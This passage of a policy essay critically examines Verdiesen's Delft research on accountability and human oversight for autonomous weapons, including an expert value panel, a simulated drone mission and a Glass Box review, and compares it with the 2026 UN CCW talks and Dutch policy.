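The participants noted an advantage and a disadvantage of each option and ranked the options. Then they ticked the values they considered relevant, discussed them, and ranked the options again. The combined order before the discussion was A, B, E, C, D, F. Afterwards, only C and D, the two automatic attacks, had changed places.

Verdiesen concludes that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options, but the evidence for this is thin. When two options have similar totals, one or two people out of twelve can reverse their order. No comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion, so the second ranking may differ because people had reread the options or had more time to think. Most participants said that they had not changed their order or had not meant to. Verdiesen suggests that some changed it unconsciously, but people may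 also just rank two nearly equal options differently the second time. One participant said that the discussion had changed how she read the options, which is better evidence but applies only to her.

Verdiesen also concludes that discussion changes how people perceive the values themselves. Her study could not show this, because participants ticked the values only once, before they discussed them.

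In both rounds the experts preferred the three options in which the drone does not attack on its own, which is more informative than the swap. Under Verdiesen's definition, only C and D describe an autonomous weapon in action, so the panel ranked the kind of weapon she was studying below every alternative except "none of these is acceptable", which came last. Twelve invited experts can't represent their professions, but this preference was the same after the discussion.

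Participants in the discussion also interpreted the 99% figure differently. An expert in computer vision thought it was too uncertain and made the system harder to understand without improving it. Military participants who were not experts in the technology took it as a sign of greater reliability. The computer-vision expert had reason for concern, because even if the figure is accurate for each of three people and the errors are independent, the chance that all three identifications are correct is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%. In a hundred such attacks, the drone would misidentify at least one person in about three. The figure may also be inaccurate, because a program's confidence score need not match how often it is right.

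Of the 16 values on the list, the experts picked eight: safety, meaningful human control, proportionality, accountability, responsibility, predictability, reliability and explainability. Explainability fits poorly with a method that treats the weapon as a black box. When Verdiesen asked what was missing, participants named distinction, necessity and precaution, among others. These are basic principles of the law of war, so their absence from a list meant for weapons is surprising.

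Verdiesen then asked four outside experts to reflect on the results. Two replied, and both said they could use the results in their work. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

### A simulated surveillance flight

The next step, a simulated drone mission, should have taken its norms from the panel's values, but it used norms that the Dutch armed forces already had. In *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021) wanted to address what they saw as a lack of methods for putting accountability into practice in the socio-technical layer, where people work with the machine. Verdiesen writes that she is convinced the panel's values could become observable norms, but that research is needed to find out how far this is possible. The Delft researchers have therefore worked on each step from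 value to check, but have not taken a single value through all of them.

The simulated drone gathers intelligence and carries no weapons, because some of the researchers were not comfortable working on an armed one. It must obey three norms:

- It must stay inside its area of operation.
- It must not cross a restricted operating zone.
- It must avoid an area where there is a threat of electronic warfare.

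The researchers modelled the procedure with Coloured Petri Nets, diagrams in which tokens carrying data move from state to state as events occur. Before the flight, the planners check that they have a map and that the weather is suitable. If they have no map, they request one, and if the weather is bad, they replan. Next they check that they know the boundaries of all three areas and request any that are missing. Then they calculate a flight path, seek approval and request a drone.

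After the flight, people compare the drone's actual path with both the three areas and the planned path. They record any violation in a debrief report, which can inform the next mission. The comparison with the planned path helps explain a violation. If the drone crossed a corner of the restricted zone while following its planned path, the planners made a mistake, but if it had left that path, something went wrong in the air.

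But the simulation closes neither the gap in oversight (block 2) nor the gap in control (block 5), because the researchers assume that nobody can communicate with the drone in flight. Verdiesen's diagram of the mission does fill each of the blocks for the flight itself, with the coordinates that the planners supply beforehand in block 2, the black box in block 5 and the comparison that people make afterwards in block 8. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), defines human oversight of automated decisions as at least one person monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. In the simulated mission, someone evaluates the flight after the drone has landed, when it is too late to intervene. Verdiesen leaves a scenario with in-flight communication for future work.

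In the review stage, the diagram names the drone as the actor, but a drone cannot account for itself in Bovens's sense. The actor should be whoever planned or approved the flight. The diagram names the mission debrief as the forum, but a debrief within the armed forces is not independent. Verdiesen made the same objection to the targeting process.

The three norms are also very easy to check, since this takes only a map and a record of where the drone went. Even that record could be unreliable if the drone strayed into the area of electronic warfare, where an enemy might interfere with its positioning. For an armed drone, the most important norm would be to attack only combatants, and to check this someone would have to identify the people it killed. Verdiesen suggests extending the simulation to privacy, other human rights and "fuzzier norms", which would be a much harder test of the method.

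The researchers could have tested the model more thoroughly. A program can check every state such a model can reach to establish, for example, whether a drone could ever take off without approval. Verdiesen names suitable software but says that using it requires experience with particular programming tools. As an alternative, she suggests asking military drone pilots whether the steps match what they do, but she tried neither approach. She acknowledges that the simulation, the framework and the method for feeding lessons back into the next mission have not been rigorously validated. The simulation shows that one can write down criteria before a flight and compare the flight with them afterwards.

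### What happens when the requirement is wrong

That feedback method was adapted from the World Bank. Verdiesen illustrates it with the road drone, which scored 97%, 100% and 100%. The Ministry of Defence and the audit committee discovered only after the attack that the requirement specified an average.

A Glass Box would not have caught this error. The drone met the required average of 99%, so the observation stage would have reported no violation. Verdiesen says that the relevant feedback for her framework is whether the system complied with the criteria set before deployment, and here it did. The ministry found the problem only because someone looked at the individual scores behind the average. Reviewers therefore have to question the norms as well as check compliance with them, and for that they need more data than they need to check compliance alone.

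The error also gets worse as groups get larger. An average of 99% can include a score as low as 97% in a group of three, 90% in a group of ten, and 80% in a group of twenty, if the software is completely confident about everyone else.

There is a case for applying the requirement to the average score rather than to each person's score. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a drone that attacks three people at 97%, 100% and 100% will misidentify 0.03 people per attack on average, the same as a drone that attacks three people at 99% each. A commander who cares only about the total number of mistakes has no reason to prefer one to the other. But applying the requirement to each person protects them from being killed on weaker evidence merely because the evidence against their companions is strong. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions supports applying it to each person, since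 it requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to presume that they are.

Who should settle such a question depends on the forum. In the example, the after-action review is a form of professional accountability and the audit is a form of administrative accountability. Verdiesen also allows parliament and the courts to act as forums. Bovens had doubts about the public as a forum, and Verdiesen rules it out, but she wants non-governmental organisations and citizens' advocates to have a place on the committees.

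The Article 36 committee is supposed to act on what these forums find, but it mostly reviews weapons when a state develops or acquires them. A fault that emerges in use might therefore go unreviewed for a long time. Verdiesen wants autonomous weapons reviewed more often but leaves the frequency to whoever designs a standard international procedure.

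## UN talks on autonomous weapons and Dutch defence policy

States discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a Group of Governmental Experts works on possible rules. Verdiesen attended the Group as a member of the Dutch delegation and spoke at the 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague. Santoni de Sio contributed to a discussion series of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which the Dutch foreign ministry helped to finance. This work gave the Delft researchers access to policymakers, but it does not show that anyone adopted their ideas. In the clearest case of borrowing, Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum began their framework paper from a principle the Group had already agreed, that people cannot transfer accountability to machines.

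### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW is a general convention with 128 parties, to which states add protocols on particular weapons. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. One protocol, from 1995, prohibits lasers designed to blind people. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal.

In 2023 the parties gave the Group a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which meant agreeing on the contents before deciding whether the result would be legally binding. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, this was the Group's first three-year mandate, and the parties hoped that it would finish before the end of 2025. The Group finished on 4 September 2026. A Dutch diplomat, Robert in den Bosch, chaired all 30 days of its formal meetings. At the second session in 2024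 he introduced a "rolling text", which the states revised until they adopted the final report. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he called the result "monumental" when he presented it. Austria's delegate found it well below expectations and complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

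The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should happen next. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), compared the proposals with the decision, using the conference's own documents:

| Proposal or decision | What the Group would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
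| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Decision | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The decision does not contain the word "negotiate". The Group will examine how existing law applies to these weapons, which measures would help states to follow it, and whether the law needs developing. Its report will then recommend whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. This goes further than the previous mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument. But the Group must also adopt its report by consensus, so any state that blocked treaty negotiations in 2026 can block a treaty recommendation in 2028.

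News organisations described the outcome in nearly opposite ways. The New Indian Express published AFP's report as *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the Guardian reported that the talks had collapsed just before five on the Saturday morning because of Russian objections. The conference's final document does not name the states that objected, but it records that the parties failed to adopt even an agenda or rules of procedure.

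### Who wants a treaty

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of treaty supporters, by the campaign's own count, at more than three-quarters of the number of CCW parties, though some supporters may not be parties. On 29 October, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The vote probably overstates support for a treaty, because a state can want negotiations and still prefer a non-binding instrument.

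Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to settle the remaining disagreements in negotiations instead of holding another round of discussions. Austria also warned that states would otherwise interpret the law in many different ways. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. It called the conference a missed opportunity.

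The American government argued that states could revise a non-binding instrument as technology changed and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia takes a similar view of existing law. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that human control is important, but that each state should decide what form it takes.

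The argument about flexibility has some merit. Verdiesen wants the people who deploy a weapon to reconsider its norms for each mission, and states could not revise a treaty that often. But a treaty could require every state to have a body that examines strikes, and leave the norms for each mission to the armed forces. That requirement need not depend on the latest technology.

The campaign Stop Killer Robots told the Group in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. But a treaty that covers only control might not provide the forum that Verdiesen also wants.

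### The Group's text and the framework

The report that the Group adopted in September covers weapons "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. It excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out decide on the timing and on the specific target or group of targets. In a session that the United Nations transcribed, In den Bosch explained that a specific group is one they have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the system chooses within it, the system is covered. The road drone therefore falls within the definition, because its users specified a class, members of an armed group, and the drone found the three people itself.

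This definition depends on what a system can do without an operator's intervention, so it seems to include weapons that an operator could still stop, which the Dutch definition excludes. The Group's measures encourage states to make their weapons easier to stop, which would make little sense if the definition covered only weapons that nobody can stop.

Many of the adopted elements developed from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft dated 18 December 2025. Its clauses compare with the framework's demands as follows:

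| Period | Delft framework | December draft |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Establish who answers to whom, limit the weapon's use, train operators and supply the right input | Review the weapon's legality, test it, train its users and limit its targets, area, duration and number of attacks |
| During use | Supervise the weapon's actions and have an independent institution oversee its use | Keep it under a responsible chain of command, with an understandable interface and a way to deactivate it or make it disable itself |
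| After use | Verify the result and the process, and account for both to a forum that can impose sanctions | Investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law of war, and take appropriate action |

The draft and the framework are most similar in what they require before deployment. The draft is stricter in one respect, because it would limit these weapons' targets to "military objects". Read literally, this limit would rule out the road drone's attack on three people. But the ICRC still lists a prohibition on weapons that target people among the unresolved issues, so the adopted text can't have settled whether to ban them.

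The draft does not require independent oversight during an attack, and In den Bosch's summary of the adopted elements does not mention any. The draft leaves supervision to the chain of command, as does the Dutch targeting process, which Verdiesen considers insufficiently independent. It also does not require independent inspection between missions, which would be more practical than oversight during an attack.

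The draft says states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, that it can destroy or disable itself, or both. A weapon that destroys itself after an hour would therefore comply even if nobody could stop it during that hour. The adopted version weakens this further by requiring a means of stopping or disabling the weapon only where feasible.

The draft requires "effective internal mechanisms" for investigation after an attack. An army could satisfy this by investigating itself, without a court, parliament or outside auditor. The duty also applies only to incidents that may have broken the law, whereas accountability as Bovens defines it does not depend on suspected wrongdoing. If the road drone killed three fighters lawfully but for a reason nobody understood, the clause might not require anyone to explain the attack.

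States may have weakened this clause too. When In den Bosch introduced a revised draft on 3 September, he said he had reduced paragraph 46 to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Judging by its position, paragraph 46 was probably the one on investigations.

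The draft also does not require a record of how the weapon chose its target. In informal talks before the March 2026 session, some participants pointed out that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. For the Delft framework, traceability may be the most serious of these omissions, because the technical accountability gap remains open without a log. Requiring a log would be a more modest demand than creating an independent monitor.

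The draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" rather than "meaningful human control". Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that this wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also do not require constant direct control, but they would not accept that a normal chain of command is always enough.

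Some stronger provisions were dropped before the Group adopted its report. The December draft would have barred states from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, except for training and for developing countermeasures. In den Bosch removed the paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already had. The ICRC says a prohibition on unpredictable weapons was also left out, despite wide support.

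### Legal reviews and the thesis's recommendations

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it. In her policy recommendations, Verdiesen observes that very few countries have a formal procedure for this, and those that do interpret the obligation differently. She recommends drafting an international standard for the reviews and sharing good practice between states.

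The December draft encourages states to share their practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. This resembles part of her recommendation, but there is no evidence that it came from her. Other states were already working on the subject. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists an Australian paper on expert meetings about the legal review of autonomous weapons.

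The draft also calls for a new review when a modification significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. The corrected confidence requirement in the road example would presumably qualify. But a forum's finding alone would not trigger a review, because the armed forces could ignore the audit and keep using the same software without modifying it.

The draft does not include her main proposal, an international standard. A standard would face opposition from states such as Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I and insisted that each state conduct reviews according to its own obligations. The United States has not joined the protocol either. A standard could still be useful as voluntary guidance, but only for governments willing to follow it.

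Reviewers would also have to agree on which components belong to the weapon system. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the Group's description of a weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". In a network, a sensor may detect a target, a separate program may analyse the data, and a third component may carry out the attack, and these components can change from one attack to the next. Sari suggests that equipment that is not itself a weapon might then need an Article 36 review merely because it could contribute to an attack. The changing set of components would also complicate a Glass Box, which needs a clear system boundary because it checks inputs and outputs.

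Secrecy is a smaller problem for the Glass Box because the method needs neither source code nor training data. Türkiye said that nothing in the Group's report should require states to share either. The method does need records of the system's inputs and outputs, which governments may be just as reluctant to share after a strike.

Verdiesen's other recommendations are broader. She expects autonomy to require changes in military control, including new training and perhaps new institutions and design methods such as Value Sensitive Design. The December draft includes training, but so did Horowitz and Scharre's 2015 primer, so this is weak evidence of Delft influence. The draft would also have states apply its rules when they design weapons, but it doesn't prescribe a method. She also recommends value deliberation for civilian policy, for example when a municipality redesigns a park or the government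 seeks views on reducing nitrogen. This lies outside the UN talks, and a panel of twelve weapons experts is little evidence for it.

### Dutch policy

The Netherlands already has a committee for Article 36 reviews, the Advisory Committee on International Law and the Use of Conventional Weapons. Because it advises the minister of defence, it is useful before a purchase but less suitable as an independent forum after a strike. Verdiesen proposes that the committee act if a forum finds that the road drone's requirements were ambiguous. If the committee had approved the drone, it would then be dealing with a problem it had missed itself. Her proposal would be stronger if another body decided whether the committee's response was adequate.

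Much of the Dutch position draws on advice from the AIV and the CAVV. Their 2015 report, *Autonomous weapon systems: the need for meaningful human control*, placed control in what they called the wider loop, where people choose targets and weapons and plan an attack before launch. They did not support a moratorium, and the government largely accepted their advice the following year. In its 2022 reply to their 2021 report, "Autonomous weapon systems: the importance of regulating and investing" (translated title), the government supported prohibiting fully autonomous weapons and regulating partially autonomous ones.

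How much this would prohibit depends on the meaning of "fully". In the 2015 report, a fully autonomous weapon is one with no human even in the wider loop. The road drone does not qualify, because people decide to deploy it and set its criteria. It would fall under regulation instead, even though nobody can stop it after launch. The kind of weapon Verdiesen studied could therefore remain legal, and the rules on its use would have to provide accountability.

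The Group's text may differ considerably from what the Dutch government wants from those rules, because In den Bosch was looking for wording that 128 states could accept. The government presented the agreement as an achievement, and according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced it himself. But chairing the talks did not commit the Netherlands to independent oversight of its own weapons.
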